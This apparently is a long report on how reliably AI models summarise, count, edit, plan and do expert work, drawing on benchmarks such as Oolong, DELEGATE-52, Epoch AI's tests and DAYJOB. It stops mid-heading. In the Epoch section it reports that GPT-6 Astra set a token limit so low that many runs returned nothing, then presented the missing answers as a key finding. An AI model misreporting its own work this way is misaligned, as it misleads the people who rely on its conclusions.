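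Many office tables also include counts, and to produce these a model has to account for every item rather than just pick out the main points. Suppose 200 customers comment on a leisure centre and parking is the most common complaint, made by 60 of them. A model that skips half the comments can probably still identify the main complaint, but it can't count how many people made it.

Now suppose the model reads every comment and classifies each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that it gets all 200 right is

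0.98^200 ≈ 0.018,

or about 2%. But on average it gets only four comments wrong. Even if all four errors affect the parking count in the same direction, the model reports 56 or 64 complaints instead of 60, which is 28% or 32% of customers instead of 30%. That is fine for a slide about what customers want.

A few sorting errors matter if the comments are votes on a proposal and the true result is 101 to 99, or if everyone who asked for a refund has to get one. A model can also get the overall proportions almost exactly right and still misfile the only report of a broken pool drain. Errors also tend to cluster. A model that takes sarcasm literally will misread most of the sarcastic comments, and if those are mainly about parking, the proportions will be wrong too.

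The other half of Oolong tests models on this kind of task. Bertsch and colleagues combined short texts, such as messages to sort into spam and not spam, into inputs of up to four million tokens. They then asked the models which label was most common, how many texts had it, or whether it became more frequent after a certain date. They removed texts that two weaker models both mislabelled, so sorting any single text should be easy. Most models still scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens.

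The models had more trouble picking out the relevant texts and adding them up than classifying them. When the researchers put the correct label next to every text, scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The survey example doesn't account for the difficulty of selecting and adding up texts. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) found a similar weakness with much shorter lists. When a model had the whole record in front of it, its accuracy at counting events fell from 100% to 80% as the average number of events rose from 14 to 53.

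Some models in the Oolong test left many questions unanswered, a failure that a user would at least notice. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit on reasoning in 45% of cases.

Newer results still show scores falling with length. Sandlund gave GPT-5.4 the same type of task, with 30 questions at each length, and its score fell from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.48 at 320,000. Random guessing would have scored about 0.2. Oolong marks counts more harshly than most offices would, because it multiplies the mark by 0.75 for every unit of error. Reporting 64 parking complaints instead of 60 would hardly change a slide, but it would earn 0.32.

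### Splitting the input and using code

Counting is easy for a computer program, so one remedy is to have the model read and a program count. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, tested this on 199 Oolong questions. Their main agent writes a script that starts many subagents, separate agents that each read a small part of the input, and then combines their answers. This scored 81.4% with GPT-5 and 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In earlier research, GPT-5 scored 59.2% when given the whole text at once and 71.8% as a single coding agent. The coding agent did worse than the subagents because it searched for patterns in the text instead of reading each entry.

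GPT-5 with subagents was still weaker on exact counts, scoring 69.3%, compared with more than 86% on questions about labels, users and comparisons. Part of that gap comes from Oolong's harsh scoring. The main agent also sometimes answered directly instead of splitting the work among subagents.

Splitting a document can also make up for using a smaller model. Sandlund trained a small open-weight model to divide a document among copies of itself, each given at most 8,000 tokens. At 320,000 tokens it scored 0.47, almost the same as GPT-5.4 given the whole document. Models without such training often split the work badly. Claude Opus 4.6 used up $300 on a 100-question test by creating huge numbers of subagents, and then overcounted. More generally, *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on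 long tasks when given only a short stretch of text at a time.

Splitting a text works best when the parts make sense on their own. A survey comment usually does, but a remark like "Fine, let's do that" in a meeting is unclear without the discussion before it. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and code to work with the *Critical Role* transcripts, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts whole. Their agent was simple, with a keyword search and at most five steps, so a better one might not lose as much. Code also helps only if the system uses it. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* includes a system whose counter is triggered by certain keywords. On one set of records, it answered every question correctly when the wording was "how many times", but only 46.7% when it was "how often".

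For an office with 200 survey comments, the simplest approach is probably to have the model put each comment in its own spreadsheet row with a label, then count the labels with a formula. The arithmetic will then be right, and anyone who doubts a total can filter the rows and read the comments.

### What to check against the source

A current model's summary is good enough for deciding whether to read a document, or for getting the gist of one that nobody will act on. Models are also reliable enough for most purposes at finding a single, clearly labelled fact and, when a program does the counting, at giving rough proportions from a large set of comments.

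Minutes need checking before anyone acts on them, especially the decisions, names and deadlines. Any summary that someone will quote or use to justify a decision also needs checking, because its conclusion may be broader than the source's. These checks are fairly quick, since the reader can see the doubtful claim and look it up.

Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the output points to them. Someone has to reread the contract to be sure that a list of its deadlines is complete, which can take up much of the time the model saved. Comparing the list with a second model's takes less work and will catch some gaps, but not a deadline that both models missed. If missing one item could have serious consequences, as with deadlines, drug allergies or refund requests, a person should still read the whole source.

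## How faithfully do models rewrite, convert and edit documents?

A reader who doubts a summary can check it against the source, but a rewritten or edited document often replaces the original, so the next person to open it may have nothing to compare it with.

Rewriting, converting and editing each require different things to stay the same. When a model changes the tone of a text, it should keep every fact, promise and qualification. "We should be able to deliver in March" can become warmer or blunter, but it mustn't become "We will deliver in March". When a model converts a file to another format, it has to preserve the values and the links between them, so that each payment keeps its date and payee, and a spreadsheet total remains a formula that updates. When a model edits a working document, such as a budget that a team changes every week, it should make the requested change, update anything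 that depends on it, and leave everything else as it was.

### Rewriting for tone or clarity

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and language models revise the same essays. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three small models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and asked for several kinds of revision, from a general improvement to grammar corrections alone. They then turned every version into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how far each revision had moved from the draft.

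The students' own revisions shifted the text slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions shifted it much further and mostly in the same direction, whichever model was used. The models made large shifts even when asked for minimal edits. They also roughly doubled the amount of positive and negative emotional language.

Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning, so a large shift doesn't prove that an argument changed. In one published example, though, the argument did change. A student wrote that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and wrote "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's reason but keeps the conclusion, so the sentence no longer makes sense.

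The set-up may partly explain these changes. The models were also given the expert's comments, which could include requests for better evidence or reasoning, so they saw deeper criticisms even when asked to fix only the grammar. But an office worker who pastes in a draft with a manager's comments does much the same thing. Larger models may well make fewer changes of this kind. Losing a "perhaps" seldom matters in a friendly email, but it could matter a great deal in a letter to a client about liability.

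### An edit and its inverse

Damage from editing is hard to measure because there is usually no correct version to compare the result with. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, got round this by asking models to make a change and then undo it. A perfect model would return the original document. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, and a test on it works like this:

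1. The model receives the ledger and an instruction to split it into separate files by expense category.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the rebuilt ledger with the original and scores the match from 0 to 100.
4. The model starts again from its own rebuilt ledger with a different edit, such as converting the amounts to euros or the whole file to Beancount, a plain-text accounting format. After ten round trips, it has edited the ledger 20 times.

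The scoring differs by field. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score because the amount is the same. A simple count of altered characters would wrongly penalize the second change more than the first.

Most documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it doesn't need, such as the organisation's policy on reimbursing expenses. The table below gives the scores of six of the 19 models. The last column counts the runs in which the score fell by at least 10 points in a single round trip.

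| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

A short trial can be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same after two edits but were almost 16 points apart after 20. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after the 20 edits. Python code was the only field in which most models met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

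Sudden large drops account for over 80% of every model's losses, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. In 62% of Gemini's runs there was no such drop, and the published figures imply that those documents lost fewer than five points on average. The other 38% lost about 50 points each from large drops. Someone who put ten documents through this process with Gemini could expect about six to come back nearly intact and four badly damaged, with no indication of which were damaged.

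Giving models tools didn't improve their scores. When Laban and colleagues let GPT-5.4 read and write files and run Python, its final score was 68.3, compared with 71.5 without tools, and three older GPT models also did worse. In principle, a program can move ledger entries without retyping them, but GPT-5.4 used code alone for only 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10%. The researchers had also left out tasks that a short program could do by itself, which limited how much tools could help.

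Longer documents and irrelevant files lowered scores. In a test with documents from five fields, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. In the main test, removing the irrelevant files raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

### Does the damage compound?

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost 3.2% of what remained on every round trip, as it did on the first, it would have finished with

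100 × 0.968^10 ≈ 72.

Gemini finished at 80.9. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 would have finished at about 56, but it finished at 71.5. The damage accumulates, but more and more slowly. Gemini lost 13.4 points in the first five round trips and 5.7 in the last five.

One likely reason is that most documents have fewer than ten edits, so later round trips repeat earlier ones, and repetition does less harm. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's final score was 87.1 when it repeated a single edit ten times and 66.9 when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues suspect that the losses would have been greater with ten different edits for every document.

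Averaging can also produce a slowdown. Suppose half of the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 6.4% on every round trip. The average loss starts at 3.2%, but the average score after ten round trips is about 76, rather than the 72 that a constant 3.2% loss would give, because the fragile documents have less and less left to lose.

For GPT-5.4, the gap between the shortest and longest documents grew from 7.2 points after one round trip to 31.5 after ten. That growth is serious, but the researchers overstate it when they write that the effect of document length "snowballs", because ten times as many edits made the gap only a little over four times as wide. The losses did continue, however, and GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 when the researchers extended the test to 100 edits.

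### Errors that are hard to see

Weaker models mostly lost content, while stronger ones mostly altered it. Missing items account for 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Altered content is harder to notice. Counting the rows of a ledger will reveal that three entries are missing, but if a taxi fare has moved from travel to catering, the row count and the grand total are both still right.

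Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging and sorting items into categories, scored lower than local changes to the text. So did edits that require knowledge of a particular format, which suggests that models may also struggle with conversion. These patterns are weak, however. The strongest correlation, −0.08 for splitting and merging, explains less than 1% of the variation in scores and comes from GPT-5.2 alone. Average scores also fell from 94.0 for edits with one kind of operation to 82.6 for edits with five, though few edits need that many.

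The type of document mattered somewhat more. GPT-5.2 did better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose. An office might get better results with a long table of payments than with the report that explains them.

LLM judges miss much of this damage. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how closely thousands of rebuilt documents matched the originals in meaning. The rank correlation with the field-specific scores was 0.63, where 1 would mean that both measures put the documents in the same order. The correlation fell to 0.47 when the researchers left out documents whose length had changed by more than a fifth, which are easy to spot. The judge tended to overrate damaged documents that still looked right.

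Some of this disagreement may come from how the scoring programs weight different parts of a document. It is still a reason to be wary of the high marks GPT-4o gave for transformation tasks in Haase and colleagues' comparison.

### What the round trips leave out

When a round trip introduces errors, we can't tell which of the two edits caused them. A model might split the ledger perfectly and then mix up entries while merging it, which wouldn't affect a bookkeeper who only wanted the split. If both edits did equal damage, Gemini's first loss of 3.2% would be about 1.6% per edit.

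The method can also score models too highly, because a half-finished edit is easier to undo. When Laban and colleagues had an LLM judge review a sample of the edits, it classed 16.7% as only partly carried out.

Every edit in the benchmark also has to be reversible, which rules out most rewriting for tone. Some conversions don't reverse exactly, even when every step is correct. At 0.85 euros to the dollar, $10.03 rounds to €8.53, which converts back to $10.04. The researchers made many edits reversible by having the model keep a separate record, such as the original order of the sections. An office can avoid the problem by keeping the original file.

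Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test. It emphasises that nobody checked the work between edits and that the software that gave the models tools was basic. It argues that commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification and specialised tools, but gives no figures for how much.

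Models have also improved. GPT-4o finished at 14.7, and GPT-5.4, which came out only 16 months later, finished at 71.5. No one seems to have published a rerun with the models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

### Single edits to Office files

The most recent evidence comes from a test in which each request has to be right only once. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested the AI products WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex (running a model labelled gpt-6-sol) on 170 requests to change Excel, PowerPoint and Word files. A program checked whether each product had made every required change and left everything else alone.

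Codex made every requested change on the 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. In many offices this would matter only if the sheet contained sensitive data, such as salaries. The three products each passed between 50% and 63% of the 70 medium tasks.

On the medium tasks, WorkBuddy made some edits that were right but still caused problems. In one file it produced the correct average but, according to the tester, replaced the formula with a fixed number, so the cell won't update when the data change. In another it changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the invoice must be compliant. It handled one quite complicated request perfectly, carrying a corrected electricity total through a workbook, a chart in a slide deck and the conclusions drawn from them.

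None of the three products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, each of which involved a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a document. This result is difficult to interpret because the checks can reject legitimate alternatives, such as different wording, and no person reviewed the outputs. The tasks also share four sets of source material, so one overly strict check could fail many of them. With partial credit, Codex still averaged 51 out of 100. The products ran under different conditions, so the results can't reliably rank them.

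Some failures came from changing too little. In one of WorkBuddy's files, a new rule counted any flight at least 15 minutes late as delayed, but the summary still listed a flight exactly 15 minutes late as on time. *EditPropBench* (2026) measures this problem in scientific manuscripts, where changing one fact makes other sentences wrong. In the harder cases, where those sentences refer to the fact indirectly, the five models tested made between 15% and 71% of the necessary changes, none of which find-and-replace can make. Having the best model plan its edits first lowered its score from 71% to 56%.

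*DocOps* (2026) found that agents working on files in their native formats did substantially worse on tasks with more interdependent steps and more structure to preserve.

### Small edits and automatic checks

One remedy is to stop models from rewriting text that doesn't need to change. In *PatchWrite* (2026), a model proposes a small patch to a draft scientific article, and the system keeps the patch only if the document still compiles and passes a check on its evidence. Readers compared 16 pairs of drafts, one patched and one with the whole section rewritten. Both versions fixed the original fault, but when the facts had to stay the same, readers preferred the patched draft every time. The checks are better at preventing damage than at confirming that the fault is fixed. In a larger test, which used a single model and very short articles, about 85% of the accepted patches fully fixed the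 fault.

In *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, Danjou argues, in response to Laban and colleagues, that programmers solved this problem for human workers twenty years ago with automatic checks on their code, but have forgotten to apply the same checks to models. Similar checks would work for a ledger. After the model has split and merged it, a program can confirm that every entry still has the same date, payee, amount and category, and list any that differ, so that a person has to read only those.

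Automatic comparison also works for prose if the edit is small. A change of tone alters nearly every sentence, so someone has to check the names, figures, dates and promises against the original, along with words like "perhaps" and "unless".

If a model edits the same document every week, each new version should be compared with the last one that a person checked. A program that compares only the two latest versions will miss an error from an earlier edit, because both versions contain it.

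## How well do models plan, propose and design?

A plan is harder to check than a summary or an edited ledger because there is no original to compare it with. Suppose a manager asks a model to plan a leaving party for 40 people with a budget of £600. The manager doesn't specify the venue, food or speeches, so the model has to choose, and a lunch in the office may be as good as an evening in a pub. Anyone can check that the plan is within budget, but its quality also depends on things the manager may not have mentioned, such as whether the departing colleague hates being the centre of attention.

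A plan can also be well formed and still not work. It can have a timeline, a budget and a list of risks, yet depend on a caterer who needs two weeks' notice for a party one week away. Someone would have to call the caterer to discover the problem. Conceptual tasks scored lowest in the comparison by Haase and colleagues, but nobody carried out the plans, so the scores reflect only how they read.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

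Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies progress in AI, has tested models on tasks its own staff do. This is useful for open-ended work because the people who set the tasks know what they want. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher gave agents three tasks, and they failed all of them. One was to write a newsletter article about a survey. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft left out some of the survey questions and explained the results with claims the data didn't support. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the researcher still preferred to rewrite the article from scratch.

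Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the larger October test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

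In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, produced work that met 65% of the rubric items Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. The researchers warn that 65% doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the items they met may have been the easier ones.

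On a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too cluttered with information to communicate anything well. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. A finished chart doesn't show what its designer left out, so examples may not help much with this problem.

The other failure came when GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. The low limit alone would have done little harm, because researchers run pilots partly to catch mistakes like this. But Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, which could have misled a reader who saw only its conclusions.

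Epoch also dropped the task of making a basic chart because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 now makes an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Removing tasks once models can do them makes models look less capable on the test. If the chart had stayed in as a twelfth task with full marks, and all tasks counted equally, the average would have risen only to about 68%, but the number of tasks ready to hand over would have gone from none to one. Fable 5.1 does much worse when it has to decide what a chart should show than when the request specifies most of the choices.

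Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capabilities. High benchmark scores evidently don't guarantee work that an employer would accept unchanged.

These results come from one employer with unusual work and its own standards. Many offices would be happy with a chart that Epoch's designers would reject, and few need anyone to design experiments. Eleven tasks with one attempt each are also too few to distinguish models with similar results. The examples of what went wrong are probably more useful to other employers than the 65%.

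### Research ideas before and after execution

Finding out whether a proposal works requires carrying it out, which is expensive. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested research ideas about language models this way. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from human researchers, without knowing which were which.

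For the new study, the researchers recruited 43 experts and gave each of them one idea at random, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. The experts spent an average of 103 hours each on running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details, such as the choice of dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

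| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four criteria, but afterwards they scored lower on all four. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly further on every criterion, while the human ideas kept nearly the same scores on everything except the overall mark. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain this, because they would have marked down the human ideas as well.

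The study doesn't establish that the AI's ideas were worse after execution. With each idea counted once, the differences are not statistically significant. They become significant on most criteria if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about AI ideas. The people who carried out the AI's ideas also spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113. That may have hurt the results, although weak ideas may take less time to test. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and on how faithfully the projects followed the original ideas.

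Experts could tell little from reading a proposal about how it would turn out. In most cases, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated. For the AI's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the ideas that most excited reviewers on paper tended to get lower excitement scores after execution. A manager who reads a model's proposal and finds it promising is in the same position as the reviewers who scored ideas before execution, usually with less expertise.

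Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, but more recent agents have also struggled to turn ideas into results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a technique for training AI models and show that it worked. Their best attempts achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a technique that human researchers had recently published, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is a demanding comparison, since most researchers' ideas don't match a successful published method either. The early results also use only one such method.

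Models can sometimes reach the same ideas as researchers. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a system ran the experiments that models proposed and used the results to guide the search for better ones. Several of the models' ideas matched those in recent research papers. Most office proposals can't be tested automatically, but a small trial would serve the same purpose. For example, an office could try a model's new filing system on one drawer before adopting it.

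### Better designs, less valuable questions

Current models can write convincing proposals. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), 19 models proposed studies of American politics, each with a question and a method for answering it. Doctoral students and LLM judges compared these with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who was one of Hall's advisers. The graders didn't know which proposals came from models.

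Graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but nearly all the OpenAI and Anthropic models released in 2026 beat Snyder on design. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, a method that makes it easy to mistake other differences between the states for the policy's effect. Newer models looked for natural experiments, where chance or an arbitrary rule separates similar groups.

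But graders still found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's. This result is hard to interpret because the human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest there may be no shared standard of a good question for a model to meet. Many office proposals have the same problem. Two directors can disagree about whether a customer survey is worth doing, even if the questionnaire is well designed.

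The designs in this test look better than Epoch's experience would suggest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble designing experiments someone could act on. One likely reason for the difference is that Hall and Myers' graders judged written proposals, while Epoch had a model run a pilot. A grader can easily miss a token budget that is too low when reading a proposal, even though it would ruin the experiment.

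*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) also found that models did better on the general problem than on the details. It gave automated research systems the literature behind a human paper and measured how closely their ideas matched the paper's. The ideas fully matched 24% of the checklist items about the research problem, but only 5% each for the gap in existing research, the motivation and the method. These figures measure resemblance to one paper, not the quality of the ideas, because two researchers with the same problem could choose different methods and both be right.

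### Ideas that resemble one another

A model's ideas can each be good but too similar to one another. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes the first study by Si and colleagues, in which the agent generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic and the system had to remove duplicates as well as rank the ideas. If many of a model's ideas are duplicates, asking for more produces fewer and fewer new ones. Someone who asks for 40 product names may get the same few with slight changes.

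More recent work finds a similar lack of variety. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated research ideas with later human papers that built on the same earlier work. The AI's ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that marked the next year's new research, while the human papers covered 36.5%, although each idea or paper contained about 12 keywords on average. The human researchers probably had an advantage, since they could read other work published in the meantime.

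Pipeline Mag's *AI Models Beat Humans on the Design Brief* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises Design Creativity Bench, a benchmark for app and website design. All 15 models met more than 90% of the criteria in each brief, and the best did better than the human reference. But the models' designs looked more like one another than like human designs, and they varied less from one brief to the next. Designs were similar even between models from different companies, so switching providers probably won't produce a more distinctive look.

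Scoring each design separately against a rubric can't reveal a lack of variety. If ten estate agents each ask a model for a new website, all ten sites may meet the brief but be too similar to stand out. This hardly matters for an event checklist, where people usually want the standard answer.

Similar ideas can still be good ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) cites a study in which models with human guidance found more strategically viable solutions than people did, and another in which ChatGPT was very good at everyday creative problems but struggled to come up with radical innovations. Most office work needs everyday creativity far more often than radical innovation.

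### Schedules that a program can check

Scheduling is an open-ended task in which part of the answer can be definitely wrong. Suppose an assistant has to fit six one-hour meetings into three slots before lunch and three after it. The budget review must come before the board call, Priya is free only in the morning, and a job interview has to be in the first slot after lunch. There are 720 possible orders. The interview has one possible slot and Priya's meeting has three. The other four meetings can go in 24 orders, half of which put the budget review before the board call, so

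1 × 3 × 24 / 2 = 36

schedules meet every requirement. A program can check a proposed schedule instantly. It can't choose among the 36 unless someone explains what would make one better than another, such as the director's dislike of back-to-back calls.

There is little direct evidence on how current models handle office schedules. Haase and colleagues had models plan a working day, but no program checked the plans for clashes. The closest recent evidence comes from the video game Slay the Spire, in which players build a deck of cards and choose a route through a series of fights. A choice that helps now can cause trouble much later. It is easy to check whether the plan worked, because the player either wins or loses.

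Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The models' training data may contain a lot about the game, so the researchers also tested models on its 2026 sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. Astra won 35% of runs at that setting, compared with about 95% for top players.

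So the best models can plan over long stretches, but they do much worse than experts when there is little room for error. An office schedule is easier in some ways, since it usually involves fewer decisions. But a player sees the result of each move and can adjust, whereas an assistant may send out a whole week's schedule before anyone notices a clash. The safest approach is probably to have the model turn the request into a list of requirements and let scheduling software find an order that satisfies them. The assistant then has to check the list, especially for missing requirements.

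### Problems that nobody asked about

Sometimes the most important part of a good answer is something the client didn't ask for. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) uses tax work to test whether models provide it. The test has 50 assignments, written and reviewed by tax experts, and the median assignment has 30 files. Surge sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding things that models can't yet do.

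In one of them, a client called Anna is selling the condo she moved out of in August 2024. She asks whether completing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. To exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, she must have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify, but didn't warn her that a long delay could be very expensive because she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. GPT-6 Astra missed this deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus found it in all five.

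Everything Astra told Anna was true, so a reviewer would notice the omission only by knowing the rule and thinking about what could go wrong with the sale. Opus's success shows that current models can do this, but Opus 5.5 made a different kind of mistake in another assignment. When a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts, it told them they weren't legally married and recommended keeping the accounts separate. Surge describes this as a plan built on an unverified assumption.

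In other assignments, the problem appears only in the files. The owner of a company that services industrial silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its jobs shows crews working in five states, so the company could owe taxes in all of them. An agent that accepts the owner's description may do every calculation correctly and still prepare the wrong returns.

An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria for the assignment. With 20 equally weighted criteria, an output could miss one and pass, but not two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed most often, in 10.8% of its attempts, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. If each model had five attempts at each assignment, as in Anna's case, these rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, which is too close to say which model is best. Work that failed could still be useful, but a tax adviser would have had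 to find and fix something in most of the outputs.

Users can ask for the missing information directly. Anna could have added, "Is there anything else about the timing that I should know?" That may well have been enough for Astra to find the deadline, although Surge's results don't show whether it would.

### Expert-level work from a short brief

The case for current models is stronger than these tests suggest. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a series of very open-ended requests. One was to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take Mollick no more than 20 minutes a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan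 with prices.

Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and regularly evaluates business plans, would have been impressed to get Fable's plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. It had the right headings and real research behind it. He stopped the experiment before the business launched, partly out of concern that it would take customers' money without giving them anything good in return. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on didn't exist yet, and Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

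Fable 5.2 was also among the models that failed to meet Epoch's standard in the same month, so the difference can't come from the model. Mollick alone chose the tasks and judged the results, and he compared the plan with good student work. Epoch asked whether it could use the output without changes, and a plan can easily match good student work without meeting that standard.

Mollick also asked Fable to recreate, in a fun and engaging way, a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The finished website covers 35 major works and annotates them with Auden's own published comments. Mollick found no major errors in it and thinks people would have taken months to make it. But Fable's first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which Mollick called "a brutal slog", and its second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. Fable also confidently explained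 the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had written about them.

Fable fixed each of these problems within minutes of being told about it, but it found none of them on its own. Mollick wasn't always sure whether the model lacked taste or the request had been too vague. Either way, someone who knew how the course should feel had to look at the first version and say what was wrong.

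## Do a task's length and cognitive demand predict failure?

A task's type gives only a rough idea of whether a model will do it well. How long the task takes a person and how much it demands of abilities such as reasoning might predict failure better. Length matters a lot in software but surprisingly little for short written answers to everyday work problems. Ratings of demand look more useful for predicting failure on individual tasks, although researchers have tested them mainly on exam-style questions.

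### How experienced workers rated 41 models

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested the effect of length across nearly the whole US economy. Their title refers to two ways AI could progress. In a crashing wave, models suddenly become able to do a group of tasks that they used to fail. In a rising tide, they improve gradually on almost everything. The study worked like this:

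1. GPT-4 went through 18,786 O*NET tasks and picked out the 11,768 in which a model could save a worker at least 10% of the time.
2. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks. Each was about 150 words long at most and contained all the information needed for an answer.
3. Five of the 41 models answered each example, in no more than 700 words. The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025.
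4. An American with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the example was realistic, rated the five answers from 1 to 9, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers didn't tell these workers that the answers came from AI.

By July 2026 the study had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 O*NET tasks. Press reports mostly quote an April version with less data. A rating of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. Answers reached this level 60% of the time. They were at least as good as an average worker's (8 or more) 49.7% of the time and better (9) 27% of the time.

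Success rates without edits ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, though the second figure covers only the written side of those jobs. Office and administrative support scored 63.9%. Management scored about 56%, as did business and financial operations. These averages include small models and models from 2023, so they understate what the best models could do even in 2025.

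### A nearly flat curve

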